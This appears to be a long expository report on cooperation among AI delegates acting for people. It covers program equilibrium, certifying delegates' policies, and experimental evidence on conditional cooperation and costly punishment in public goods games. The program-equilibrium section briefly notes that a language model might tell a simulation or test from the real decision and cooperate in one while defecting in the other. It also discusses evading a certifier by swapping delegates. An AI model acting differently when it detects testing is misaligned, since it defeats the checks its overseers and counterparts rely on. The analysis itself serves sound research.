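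A conditional promise can change what selfish players do. *Observable Contracts* (Fershtman, Judd and Kalai, 1991) showed that if everyone knows the delegates' contracts, delegation can make any Pareto optimal outcome (one where nobody could gain without someone else losing) the only equilibrium free of empty threats. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) illustrates conditional commitment with a divorce structured as a prisoner's dilemma. Each spouse can act alone, hire a tough lawyer or hire a flexible one. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and are aggressive towards everyone else. With the payoffs used earlier, if one spouse has a flexible lawyer, the other gets 3 points by hiring one too and at most 1 otherwise. Against any other choice, a flexible lawyer does as well as the best alternative,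 so hiring one is never a mistake, even if the spouses meet only once.

Letting delegates read each other's policies before contributing removes much of the difficulty of starting cooperation in groups. In repeated play, a zero-tolerance delegate has to contribute in the first round to find out whether it has partners. A delegate that can read the others' policies first may find partners just as rarely, but it loses nothing in groups without them, so its principal needn't wait for the policy to become common before adopting it.

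Delegates that tolerate a non-contributor invite free-riding, as in repeated play, because a principal does better by staying out if the other three delegates will contribute anyway. Delegates that cooperate only if all four principals take part give everyone a reason to join, but then a single principal who refuses, or who has no delegate the others can read, stops the whole group from cooperating.

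Sellers can use the same device against their customers. A shop that advertises it will match any competitor's price makes a visible conditional commitment. A rival that cuts its price then wins few customers. Kalai and colleagues cite work showing that such promises can make the monopoly price every seller's best choice.

### Programs that read each other

Conditional promises can be circular. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each promise to undercut the other by $50, which no pair of prices can satisfy. If two delegates each promise to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises whether both cooperate or both defect. A delegate avoids this circularity by responding to the other's policy instead of its action. Delegates that are programs can do this because a program's policy is a text that another program can read.

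Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, gives the example of two programmers who each decide whether to open their disk space to public use, which is again a prisoner's dilemma. Each submits a program that can read both programs. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the two programs are the same and defects otherwise. Both players then earn 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated earns at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players are selfish and play only once. The philosopher David Gauthier's constrained maximiser, who cooperates with people of the same disposition, follows a similar rule.

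Tennenholtz extends the result to any number of players and to every outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others can't prevent it from getting. Some of these outcomes are unfair. In the interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld mentions an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With the payoffs above, the first player averages 1.8 points and the second 3.8. The first player accepts this because it would otherwise get 1 point. As in Schelling's house sale, whoever commits first may dictate the terms, so a delegate that accepts any program offering it more than mutual defection could serve its principal badly.

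Comparing texts is also brittle. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that if one copy has even an extra comment in its code, the other will defect against it. Agents from two companies that independently wrote the same rule would almost certainly fail to cooperate, and so might two versions of one company's assistant. Looser checks are easy to cheat. Oesterheld told Filan about an early tournament in which many programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. As Oesterheld remembers it, the winner contained the words and defected anyway.

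A sturdier program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs will cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", then it can prove the statement. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. Since the system can prove this, Löb's theorem implies that it can also prove that both programs cooperate. The 2016 paper extends this result to programs that search only for proofs up to a certain length. However, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, warn that it may be impossible to prove anything about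 the output of a large neural network, and today's assistants run on such networks.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that needs no proofs. With a small probability ε it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. Two such programs would simulate each other endlessly if each simulation didn't have a chance ε of being the last, which limits the chain to 1/ε programs on average, or ten if ε is 0.1. The last program cooperates, and each program before it copies that move, so both original programs cooperate. Small differences in the code no longer matter. Against a program that always defects, the principal expects 1 − ε points instead of 1, a small loss.

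The calculation for generous tit-for-tat applies here too, so the other player can't gain by defecting as long as ε is at most 1/3. Oesterheld notes that this resembles tit-for-tat, except that the "previous round" happens in a simulation.

Readable code makes unconditional cooperation riskier because an exploiter can read the code to see who will tolerate defection, whereas in ordinary play it has to find out by trial. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) includes a program that cooperates only if it can prove that the other program would very probably defect against one that always defects. It therefore defects against unconditional cooperators and earns 5 points from each.

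### Opaque models, private instructions and larger groups

Experiments can test whether people treat a delegate as a commitment and whether language models use contracts and mediators, but the theory already suggests some limits.

Simulation suits opaque models better than proof does, because it needs only their outputs. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could be prompts that people write for language models. But a simulation can predict what a delegate will do only if it uses the same model, instructions and data, and the instructions may include what the principal earns or is willing to pay. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* studies programs that make the disclosure of private information conditional too, including cases where players can't cooperate without disclosure. Tenants sharing a battery might need such conditional disclosure to work out how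 much each household should fairly contribute. A neutral host could also run the simulations, so that neither principal sees the other's instructions.

The delegate must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real decision, or it could cooperate in one and defect in the other. The programs Cooper and colleagues design can't tell them apart, but a language model might notice that a test account has no history or that its payments never arrive. A company can also always deploy an assistant without disclosing how it works, and Oesterheld told Filan that these equilibria are not available in that case.

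Simulations multiply in larger groups. With three players, each program simulates two others, and each of those simulates two more unless it stops, which it does with probability ε. Each simulation therefore starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, and the process is certain to end only if ε is at least 1/2. The minimum rises to 2/3 in a group of four and 38/39 in a group of forty, where the program contributes almost unconditionally. A program could instead simulate one other player chosen at random. But if that player defects, the program can't distinguish free-riding from a response to a third player, so it may punish the wrong one.

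Cooper and colleagues solve this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how many levels of simulation remain. Any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold them down to can then be an equilibrium. Without shared random numbers, simulation can't reach every such outcome in every game, but it can in games where each player's action adds an amount to everyone's payoff that doesn't depend on the other players' actions. The four-player public goods game meets this condition, but a collective-risk dilemma doesn't.

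The amount of computation is another obstacle. With four players and five levels, the method requires 3,125 program runs unless the programs reuse results, and each run could be a call to a language model. Agents on a busy online service couldn't do this for every request, but they could check one another's policies once and rely on the result until a policy changes.

### What a certificate would have to prove

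Publishing a policy doesn't prove that the delegate follows it. In the public goods game, a certificate would have to show that the disclosed program, with all its instructions, makes the decision, and that the principal can't replace or overrule the delegate after the other players have read its policy. Otherwise, once the other three are bound to contribute, the principal could gain 12 tokens by swapping in a free-riding delegate.

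Suppose a certifier catches such a swap with probability s, in time for the others to withhold their contributions. A cheating principal then expects 20s + 44(1 − s) tokens, compared with 32 for honesty, so cheating gains nothing if s is at least 1/2. In a group of forty whose pot still multiplies contributions by 1.6, s has to be about 0.62. The check can therefore miss many cheats and still deter cheating. False alarms are more of a problem for large groups. If the check wrongly fails 1% of honest delegates, a group of forty that cooperates only when every delegate passes will do so in only 67% of rounds. But each round starts with a new check, so one mistake doesn't end cooperation permanently.

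The certificate also has to cover what the delegate does, including whether it withholds cooperation when others don't qualify. For an opaque model, this requires testing. If a delegate keeps its promise in all 300 independent trials, the tester can be about 95% confident that it breaks the promise less than 1% of the time, but only in situations like those in the test. The certificate must also cover everything the principal takes, because otherwise the principal could hold back through one agent and drain the same resource through a second account.

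The part of a policy that needs to be binding depends on the game. In a public goods game played once, it is the promise to contribute, because a selfish principal would withhold anyway. In the earlier collective-risk example, where one player contributes too little, it is the refusal to cover the shortfall. Refusing hurts the principal, who will want to overrule the delegate at the last minute. If the other players know the principal can do this, they can safely contribute too little. But if principals can't overrule their delegates and several delegates have incompatible limits, the group misses its target.

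An irrevocable delegate is also a risk to the person it represents. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) models a group whose members share the fixed cost of a representative who can exploit them. The representative's main reason not to exploit them is that members who leave stop sharing the cost. Suppose this cost is ten times what the representative can take from one member per round, exploited members always leave when they can, and each round is followed by another with probability 0.9. By the paper's formula, the threat of leaving protects members in groups of up to ten people, including the representative, if they can leave after every round. The limit falls to four people if members are locked in for five rounds, and to two if they are locked in for ten. A company whose assistant serves many customers may have similar incentives. In the public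 goods game, a principal can make a credible promise without a long lock-in, because the delegate only has to be bound from the moment the others read its policy until everyone has paid. The principal can then replace it before the next round.

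## Laboratory evidence that most people cooperate conditionally

Whether a conditional policy benefits the player using it depends on how other people respond. An ordinary public goods game doesn't show how people respond to others, because someone who contributes 5 of their 20 tokens may be reluctant to give, or may be willing to match the others and expect them to give 5. To distinguish these cases, Fischbacher and colleagues used the strategy method, asking players in advance what they would do for each possible behaviour of the others.

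### The contribution table

The 44 participants, students at the University of Zurich, played the four-player game once. After correctly answering ten questions about the payoffs, each made two decisions. They chose a single contribution without any information about the others. They also filled in a table with how much they would contribute for each whole-number average the other three might contribute, from 0 to 20.

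Either decision could affect a participant's earnings. After everyone had finished, a participant threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. That member's table determined their contribution, while the other three made their ordinary contributions. If those three gave 4, 6 and 8 tokens, an average of 6, and the selected member had entered 5 in the row for 6, the pot held 23 tokens and the selected member earned 24.2. Entering 0 would have earned them 27.2.

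The selected member in effect moves last, and then the game is over. Their entries can't influence the others or build a reputation, so a person who understands the game and wants only money should enter 0 in every row. The task resembles approving a policy for a delegate, because the participant decides in advance how to respond to each situation.

Thirteen of the 44 participants (30%) gave nothing regardless of what the others gave. Twenty-two (50%) were conditional cooperators. Six more roughly matched the others' average contribution up to 10 tokens, but gave less as the average rose above that. Of the remaining three, two followed no clear pattern, and one, who came closest to unconditional cooperation, gave a single token whatever the others did.

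Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others exactly. Most deviated in their own favour, and just 12% of the entries in this group's tables were above the others' average. Fischbacher and colleagues call this "conditional cooperation with a self-serving bias".

### Other countries and other games

Thöni and Volk (2018), in *Conditional cooperation*, combined 17 replications totaling more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperators were again the largest group, averaging 62%, and free-riders were again common. Thöni and Volk tightened the definitions because the replications had not all sorted people by the same criteria.

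In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (2009), Fischbacher and Gächter gave the table to another 140 students in Zurich. In *Conditional cooperation on three continents* (2008), Kocher, Cherry and colleagues compared students in the United States, Austria and Japan.

| Study and country | Participants | Conditional cooperators | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues, Switzerland | 44 | 50% | 30% |
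| Fischbacher and Gächter, Switzerland | 140 | 55% | 23% |
| Kocher and colleagues, United States | 36 | 81% | 8% |
| Kocher and colleagues, Austria | 36 | 44% | 22% |
| Kocher and colleagues, Japan | 36 | 42% | 36% |

With samples of 36, each share could easily be off by ten points or more, and students aren't representative of their country. But the gap between the American and Japanese samples is too large to be due to chance. If a delegate met three random partners, the chance that at least one was a free-rider would be a little under a quarter with the American sample and about three-quarters with the Japanese one. In a group of forty, a delegate should expect some free-riders almost anywhere.

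It is less clear how far a person's type carries over to other situations. Fischbacher and Gächter's participants also played ten ordinary rounds, and those whose tables rose more steeply tended to respond more strongly to what they expected from others, though the correlation was moderate (0.39). *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* reports that in games where one player moves after seeing the other's choice, most second movers changed their strategy when the payoffs changed. They were more likely to reciprocate when defecting would gain them less or would hurt the first mover more. So an assistant shouldn't assume that a principal who wants it to match the neighbours' payments into a shared battery wants the same approach on a rate-limited service.

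### Why contributions decline

Fischbacher and Gächter reshuffled the groups in each of the ten ordinary rounds, so participants had little reason to build up goodwill. Each round, participants also guessed the others' average contribution and earned a little extra for accuracy. Contributions started at about 8 tokens and fell by about 0.6 a round, to roughly 2 by the end.

Contributions can decline even without free-riders, who made up 23% of the participants, if everyone gives slightly less than the others gave. Suppose four players each contribute 20 tokens in the first round, and from then on each contributes 90% of the others' average in the previous round. They each give 18 tokens in the second round, 16.2 in the third and 7.7 in the tenth. Each player's earnings fall from 32 tokens in the first round to 24.6 in the tenth. Over the ten rounds, each earns 42 tokens less than if all four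 had matched the others' average exactly.

Fischbacher and Gächter tested this explanation by simulating their own sessions, replacing each participant with a program. When the simulated players contributed exactly what they expected from the others, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. Growing pessimism therefore didn't cause the decline, because people lowered their expectations only after contributions had fallen. When the simulated players also used the tables the participants had filled in, contributions fell much as they had in the real sessions.

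Giving every simulated player the same average table produced nearly the same decline, except in the last few rounds, when contributions levelled off among the identical players but kept falling with the real mix of types. Imperfect matching is therefore enough to start the decline, and free-riders speed it up. Fischbacher and Gächter conclude that groups need something more to sustain cooperation, such as communication or the option to punish.

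### Evidence from outside the laboratory

People who depend on a resource may behave differently from students who play a game for an hour. Rustagi, Engel and Kosfeld studied 49 groups in Ethiopia that each manage a stretch of forest (*Conditional Cooperation and Costly Monitoring Explain Success in Forest Commons Management*, 2010). They had 679 members play a two-person public goods game with a version of the contribution table. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had more young trees per hectare, a measure of the forest's condition.

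These groups also spent more time patrolling their forests, which is more useful than cutting down extra trees when a neighbour does. The study therefore supports having conditional cooperators among the users of a resource, but it doesn't show that withdrawing cooperation protects the resource. A delegate that only matched what others did, and couldn't watch for overuse or report it, might achieve much less.

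Comparing existing groups also does not establish what caused what. People may become more cooperative because their forest is doing well, or some groups may have better land. *The Interdependence of Formal Rules and Civic Capital*, Rustagi's later study of Ethiopian forests, helps check this. Good outcomes required both formal rules and civic-minded users to enforce them. The effect appeared only among young broadleaf trees, which cattle eat, and not among conifers, which cattle avoid. Better soil or rainfall would probably have helped both kinds. Enforcement also led other users to expect their neighbours to contribute more, which raised cooperation.

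Responses to strangers' generosity can be much weaker. Frey and Meier (2004), in *Social Comparisons and Pro-Social Behavior*, told some Zurich students that 64% of students had contributed to two university charity funds in the past, and told others that 46% had. Both figures were true, but for different periods. The students who saw the higher figure contributed only about two percentage points more often. Many of them had a settled habit of giving or not giving, which reading the figure in a letter did little to change.

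### Reciprocity or confusion?

A participant who wrongly believes that contributing is profitable only when others contribute will fill in the table the same way as someone who wants to be fair. That belief would be correct in some other games, including a collective-risk dilemma where the group is close to its target.

*The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports a test in which 845 participants in Lausanne filled in the table twice, once for a group of people and once for a group in which the other three players were computers. The computers contributed random amounts, and nobody received the computers' earnings. Participants had to click a button confirming that they understood they were alone with the computer.

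When playing with people, 76% of participants were conditional cooperators, compared with 69% when playing with computers. Their average contributions with computers were 89% as large as with people. A person who wants to be fair and understands the game should match other people's contributions and give computers nothing, but only 7% did so. Among participants who received a table already filled with zeros, so that free-riding took no effort, 58% still changed the entries to cooperate conditionally with the computers.

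Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, extend the objection to the decline in contributions. They had 616 participants play nine rounds in fixed groups and varied what players saw after each round. Among players who saw only their own earnings, contributions fell from 49% to 18% of the endowment. Among players who saw only what the others had contributed, contributions fell from 47% to 29%, a decline that wasn't significantly faster than among players who saw no information.

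If disappointed reciprocators caused the decline, information about others' contributions should have had a large effect. Also showing earnings sped up the decline too, although anyone who understood the game could already have calculated them. Afterwards, only 25% of participants knew that the most profitable contribution in a single round doesn't depend on what others give. When asked about their motives, 54% chose making as much money as possible and 28% chose avoiding unequal outcomes. In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West reach a similar conclusion from 237 published games.

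Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, argue that clearer instructions solve the problem of confusion. Their participants couldn't start until they had answered every control question correctly. They contributed significantly more with people than with computers, and the mix of types also differed. But Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, point out that in one of the two studies, 74% of participants still gave the wrong answer when asked whether the most profitable contribution depends on what others contribute. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, add that the research had no comparison group with the usual instructions, and that participants still cooperated substantially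 with computers.

In an experiment in Munich, researchers tried to reduce confusion by telling about half of the 93 participants that contributing nothing always earns the individual the most, and why. In that group 67% were conditional cooperators, compared with 60% of the others. This suggests that conditional cooperation isn't due to confusion, but the explanation didn't improve participants' answers to the control questions, so it may not have made them any less confused.

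Some other findings are harder to attribute to misunderstanding alone. In one set of games, conditional cooperators matched others only when the returns were high enough for matching to benefit the group, which requires some grasp of the payoffs. Fischbacher and Gächter's participants filled in similar tables whether they played ten rounds before or afterward, although Burton-Chellew and Guérin cite later work in which conditional cooperation weakened with experience. James Andreoni found in 1988 that contributions recovered when a game was restarted. People who had only learned that free-riding earns more would have had no reason to start contributing again. *Confusion and Learning in the Voluntary Contributions Game* (2012) also finds that simple learning can't produce the pattern of contributions that researchers usually attribute to conditional cooperators.

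Conditional behaviour probably has a mixture of causes. One experiment, designed to separate them, attributed at least 40% of it to confusion and similar factors. Most of the rest came from a dislike of unequal earnings, some from conformity and very little from a wish to return kindness. If that is roughly right, the 62% in Thöni and Volk's review is a fair estimate of how many people respond conditionally in this task, but it overstates how many would do so on purpose.

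### What a delegate would copy

The motive may not matter much at first for predicting what other people will do. Someone who matches others' contributions by mistake responds to a delegate's contribution just as a fair-minded person would, at least until they learn from experience that free-riding earns more. The motive matters a great deal when a developer treats people's choices as instructions. An assistant trained on its principal's past behaviour would copy choices based on a misunderstanding as faithfully as considered ones. It would do better to show the principal what each policy earns for them and for the others, and then ask which they want.

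Even when a principal understood the game, a delegate that copies the principal's contribution table exactly could end cooperation sooner than the principal would have in person. The average table in Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment comes to roughly 1 token plus 42.5% of what the others gave on average. If four delegates started at 8 tokens and applied that rule to the previous round, they would contribute 4.4 tokens in the second round, 2.8 in the third and 2.1 in the fourth. The participants took about ten rounds to fall that far. They revised their expectations slowly, and in play they gave more than their tables implied, especially early on.

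The self-serving bias may not benefit the principal either. Suppose all four delegates contribute 20 tokens in the first round. After that, three match the others' average exactly, and the fourth contributes 90% of it. The fourth delegate's principal gains 1.2 tokens in the second round and smaller amounts in the next two. But the other three delegates reduce their contributions in response, and by the eighth round the principal has earned less in total than if the delegate had matched exactly. Giving slightly less therefore benefits the principal only if the game ends sooner. In a longer game, the loss is easy to miss because the principal still earns more than each of the other three principals in every round after the first.

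A developer could correct the bias by making the delegate match others' contributions exactly. The delegate would then contribute more than many principals would have contributed themselves, so principals should know about the correction before they agree to it.

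## Punishment experiments and how they differ across societies

Costly punishment lets cooperators respond to a free-rider without contributing less themselves. Fehr and Gächter had 112 students play the four-player game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw each other's contributions and could then assign up to ten points to each of the others. Each point removed a tenth of the target's earnings from that round. The first two points cost the punisher 1 token each, and further points cost more. Nobody learned who had punished them.

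Some sessions reshuffled the groups every round, while others kept the same four people together. Average contributions, out of 20 tokens, were as follows.

| Groups | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, with punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reshuffled every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same four people | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

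When punishment became available halfway through a session, contributions jumped before anyone had used it, so the threat alone had an effect. Actual punishment also raised contributions. In the fixed groups, players who were punished after holding something back contributed more in the next round in 89% of cases, by 4.6 tokens on average.

People punished even in the reshuffled groups, where they were very unlikely to meet the same person again and so had almost nothing to gain. In 2002 the same two economists, Fehr and Gächter, reported a version with 240 students in which nobody met the same person twice. More than four in five paid to punish someone at least once. Fehr and Gächter attribute this to anger. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting someone who had contributed 2 tokens when the rest of the group gave between 14 and 18, and the median anger rating was 6 out of 7.

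A delegate that only maximises its principal's earnings would never punish a stranger whom it won't meet again. A developer could program it to do so, but the principal would then pay for a benefit that goes to the free-rider's next partners.

### The price of deterrence

Most later experiments use the simpler price from the earlier example, where the punisher pays one token for every three removed from the person punished. Spending 4 tokens on punishment then cancels the gain from withholding 20. Deterrence therefore takes one token of punishment for every five withheld, or twice that if punishment comes only half the time.

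The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiment punished free-riders much more than deterrence required. In the fixed groups, players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about 68% of their earnings for the round. At that rate, a lone free-rider who had earned 44 tokens would keep 14, but would have earned 32 by contributing.

If one of the three contributors pays all 4 tokens and the free-rider then contributes 20 tokens in the next round, the pot returns 8 more tokens to the punisher. Punishing therefore recovers its cost within a round, on average, if it works at least half the time. *When Punishment Pays* argues more generally that, in repeated games with payoffs typical of these experiments, punishment is often in the punisher's own interest, so there is no second-order dilemma.

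That goes a little too far. A contributor who leaves the punishing to others, called a second-order free-rider, gets the same 8 tokens without spending 4, so all three contributors may wait for one another to punish. In a group of forty with the same multiplier of 1.6, deterring one free-rider costs 6.4 tokens, and the free-rider's renewed contributions bring each of the other members only 0.8 tokens a round. A lone punisher would need eight rounds to recover the cost.

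People are more willing to punish free riders than selfish players would be. *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment* reports an experiment that first identified people who contribute nothing, whatever others give. In a later one-shot game, these people paid to punish other free riders about as much as conditional cooperators did. A principal's willingness to contribute therefore does not reliably predict whether they want their delegate to punish, so a developer should ask about the two separately.

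### Earnings after the cost of punishment

Higher contributions don't help a group if punishment uses up the gains. In the first round of Fehr and Gächter's experiment, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Groups with fixed members earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more by the end. Groups with reshuffled members needed nine rounds to get ahead and were earning about 10% more by the end.

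Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, found no such gain in pairs. They had 104 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 75% chance of another round after each one. Players chose one move per round, which was to cooperate, defect or punish. Punishing cost the player 1 unit and took 4 from the partner. When cooperating cost 1 unit and gave the partner 2, the option to punish raised the share of cooperative choices from 21% to 52%. When the partner received 3, the share rose from 43% to 60%. Average earnings didn't change significantly in either case.

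The more often people punished, the less they earned, and in the first version none of the five top earners ever punished. People who tended to respond to defection with punishment also earned less than those who defected in return, so punishers' lower earnings weren't just due to meeting worse partners. This is still a correlation, and people who punish a lot may play badly in other ways. But *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment* (Bone, Wallace and colleagues, 2015) also studied pairs, with one player able to punish more powerfully than the other, and came to a similar conclusion. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner cooperated. Punishing them as well brought no further benefit and sometimes provoked retaliation.

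A delegate with a single counterpart can stop cooperating, so it has little use for costly punishment. Any argument for costly punishment has to be based on interactions in groups.

Gächter, Renner and Sefton suspected that most group experiments were too short to show the benefit of punishment. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that they had 207 people play in fixed groups of three for either ten or fifty rounds. Each token in the pot returned half a token to every player. In the ten-round games, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens a round but lowered earnings by 4.7. The extra contributions alone would have raised each player's earnings by 1.8 tokens, so punishment must have cost each player about 6.5 tokens a round.

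In the fifty-round games, players contributed 9.6 tokens more with punishment than without it, and earned about 3 tokens more a round. From the start, those who could punish contributed more and punished less than people who expected only ten rounds. Their earnings fell sharply in the last round. Neighbours who will share a battery for years are in a situation somewhat like the fifty-round game, though a delegate should expect a similar problem if everyone knows when the arrangement will end.

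### Retaliation and mistakes

Players in most of these group experiments couldn't identify who had punished them, which made it hard to retaliate. In 2008 Nikos Nikiforakis added a stage to each round in which players could punish those who had just punished them. Players retaliated against about a quarter of punishments. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment at all.

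Engelmann and Nikiforakis later tested whether a longer game would solve this. Over 30 rounds, punishment raised earnings when players could not retaliate. When players had a wider choice of punishments, including retaliation, they found no evidence that groups with punishment earned more than groups without it. A delegate that punishes under its principal's name is closer to the second case, so the favourable fifty-round result may not apply to it.

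How groups begin may matter a great deal. In another experiment, only a few groups sustained long-term cooperation with punishment. Members of those groups punished cautiously and didn't retaliate when punished. Heavy punishment in the first round often provoked immediate retaliation, but free-riding also spread in groups that didn't punish low contributors.

Punishers can also misjudge who free-rode. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) compared long games in which players could see contributions accurately with games in which they couldn't. With accurate information, harsher punishment raised both contributions and net earnings. With inaccurate information, punishment of the usual strength significantly lowered net earnings, even in the long run, while very severe punishment left players about as well off as they were with no punishment.

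If the record wrongly shows one contribution in ten as zero, a contributor expects to lose a tenth of any fine. A fine of 12 tokens then no longer deters free-riding, and the other players have to raise it to 13.3. Even if all four players always contribute, these mistaken fines cost the group about 7 of the 48 tokens it gains each round from cooperating. Errors could be more common on a shared online service, where a delegate might mistake a retry after a timeout for greed.

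### Three hundred and sixty versions of the game

Punishment experiments differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell why their results disagree. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) varied 14 features of the game at once, including group size, length, payoffs and whether players could chat. They recruited 7,100 people online and tested 360 conditions in two batches, matching each game that allowed punishment to an otherwise identical game that didn't.

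In the first batch, punishment raised contributions from 73% to 80% of the endowment but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what a group earns if nobody contributes and 1 is what it earns if everyone contributes everything. In the second batch, which repeated 20 new pairs of conditions 8 to 12 times each, average earnings fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68, and this drop could be due to chance. The variation across these pairs is more informative than the average. At one extreme, punishment lowered earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and at the other it raised them from 0.63 to 0.81.

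Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that talking lets a group agree on expectations and coordinate punishment. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat. That doesn't fit easily with the fifty-round experiment, whose players couldn't chat, though the longest games in this study lasted only 30 rounds. The ratio of the punisher's cost to the target's loss hardly affected the predictions.

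When the tokens began in the pot and players decided what to withdraw, punishment worked better if they could take any amount, but worse if they had to take all or nothing. This is relevant to rate-limited services, where users also start with access to the resource and have to hold back.

Alsobay and colleagues also asked 53 academics and 500 laypeople to predict earnings with punishment in the new conditions. None of them beat a fairly simple statistical model, and the academics' average forecast was barely more accurate than guessing the same number every time. Developers should probably test a punishment feature first, even if they feel sure it will help their users.

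### One design in sixteen cities

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) compares countries, which Alsobay and colleagues didn't do. Herrmann and colleagues ran the same experiment in 16 cities, with 1,120 undergraduates in total. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with punishment, at the usual price, and ten without. The participants were similar in age and mostly middle class.

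In every city, some people paid to punish players who had contributed at least as much as they had. Herrmann and colleagues call this antisocial punishment. It was rare in Boston and Melbourne, but in some cities people punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free-riders. The table lists the cities from the least antisocial punishment to the most, with average contributions out of 20 tokens.

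| City | Without punishment | With punishment | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
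| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |

Punishment raised contributions by at least 5 tokens in each of the first eight cities, but in only one of the last eight. In five cities the change wasn't statistically significant. Without punishment, students in Muscat and Minsk contributed slightly more than those in Boston, so they weren't less cooperative to begin with.

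Punishment does less for earnings than for contributions. Each extra token contributed adds 0.6 to the group's earnings, while each token spent on punishment reduces them by 4, including the target's loss. In Boston, the 8.7 extra tokens per player were worth 5.2 tokens a round, enough to cover about 1.3 tokens of punishment per player. In Minsk, the gain could cover less than 0.4 tokens of punishment, and in Athens there was no gain.

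Antisocial punishment directly weakens deterrence. If contributors lose 6 tokens a round to it, free-riders have to lose 18 before contributing becomes the better choice. If a group punishes both equally, no amount of punishment will deter free-riding. Consistent with this, low contributors raised their contributions noticeably for each punishment point they received in cities with little antisocial punishment, but responded much less in cities where it was common. The same pattern appeared among groups within a city, which suggests that differences between countries don't fully explain it.

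### Why people punish contributors

*Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* points out that antisocial punishers pay to hurt people whose generosity benefits them. Revenge is one likely reason, because in the combined data from all sixteen cities, people punished contributors more after being punished in the previous round. They didn't know who had punished them, but could guess that it was someone who had contributed a lot.

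Some people may also care about doing better than others. Punishment usually takes 1 token from the punisher and 3 from the target, so the punisher gains 2 tokens relative to the target, whatever the target contributed. Paál and Bereczkei (2015), in *Punishment as a Means of Competition*, had 80 people play a strongly competitive public goods game. Contributions fell steadily despite punishment, which players used mainly to improve their rank. A delegate might behave the same way if its principal tells it to beat the neighbours rather than get as much as possible from the shared resource.

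Herrmann and colleagues compared their results with two national measures. One came from surveys that asked how justifiable it is to evade taxes, claim benefits fraudulently or dodge fares. The other rates the rule of law, including confidence in the police and courts. Where people disapproved more strongly of cheating, participants punished free-riders more and contributors less. Where the rule of law was stronger, participants also punished contributors less, but they did not clearly punish free-riders more.

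With only sixteen cities, these comparisons can't establish which feature of a society matters. National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* reports that the economist Herbert Gintis linked the results to democracy, since six of the countries with the least antisocial punishment also rank high on civil liberties and press freedom. China doesn't fit this pattern, because Chengdu had little antisocial punishment.

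Students in one city also can't represent a whole country. In later experiments with one-shot games, students in Morocco and Turkey contributed less than students in Britain and the United States, mainly because they expected less from others, but they punished in much the same way. This result and the earlier one could both be right, because players in a one-shot game have no later round in which to take revenge.

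In 2006, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues looked beyond students, reporting experiments in 15 populations that included foragers, herders and small farmers. In one game, an observer could pay to fine someone who had shared too little of a sum of money with another person. Some people in every population were willing to pay to punish, and this willingness grew as the division became more unequal. It varied a great deal between populations, and those that punished more also tended to be more generous. The games involved dividing money, so they show that the impulse to punish is widespread but don't test whether punishment protects a shared resource.

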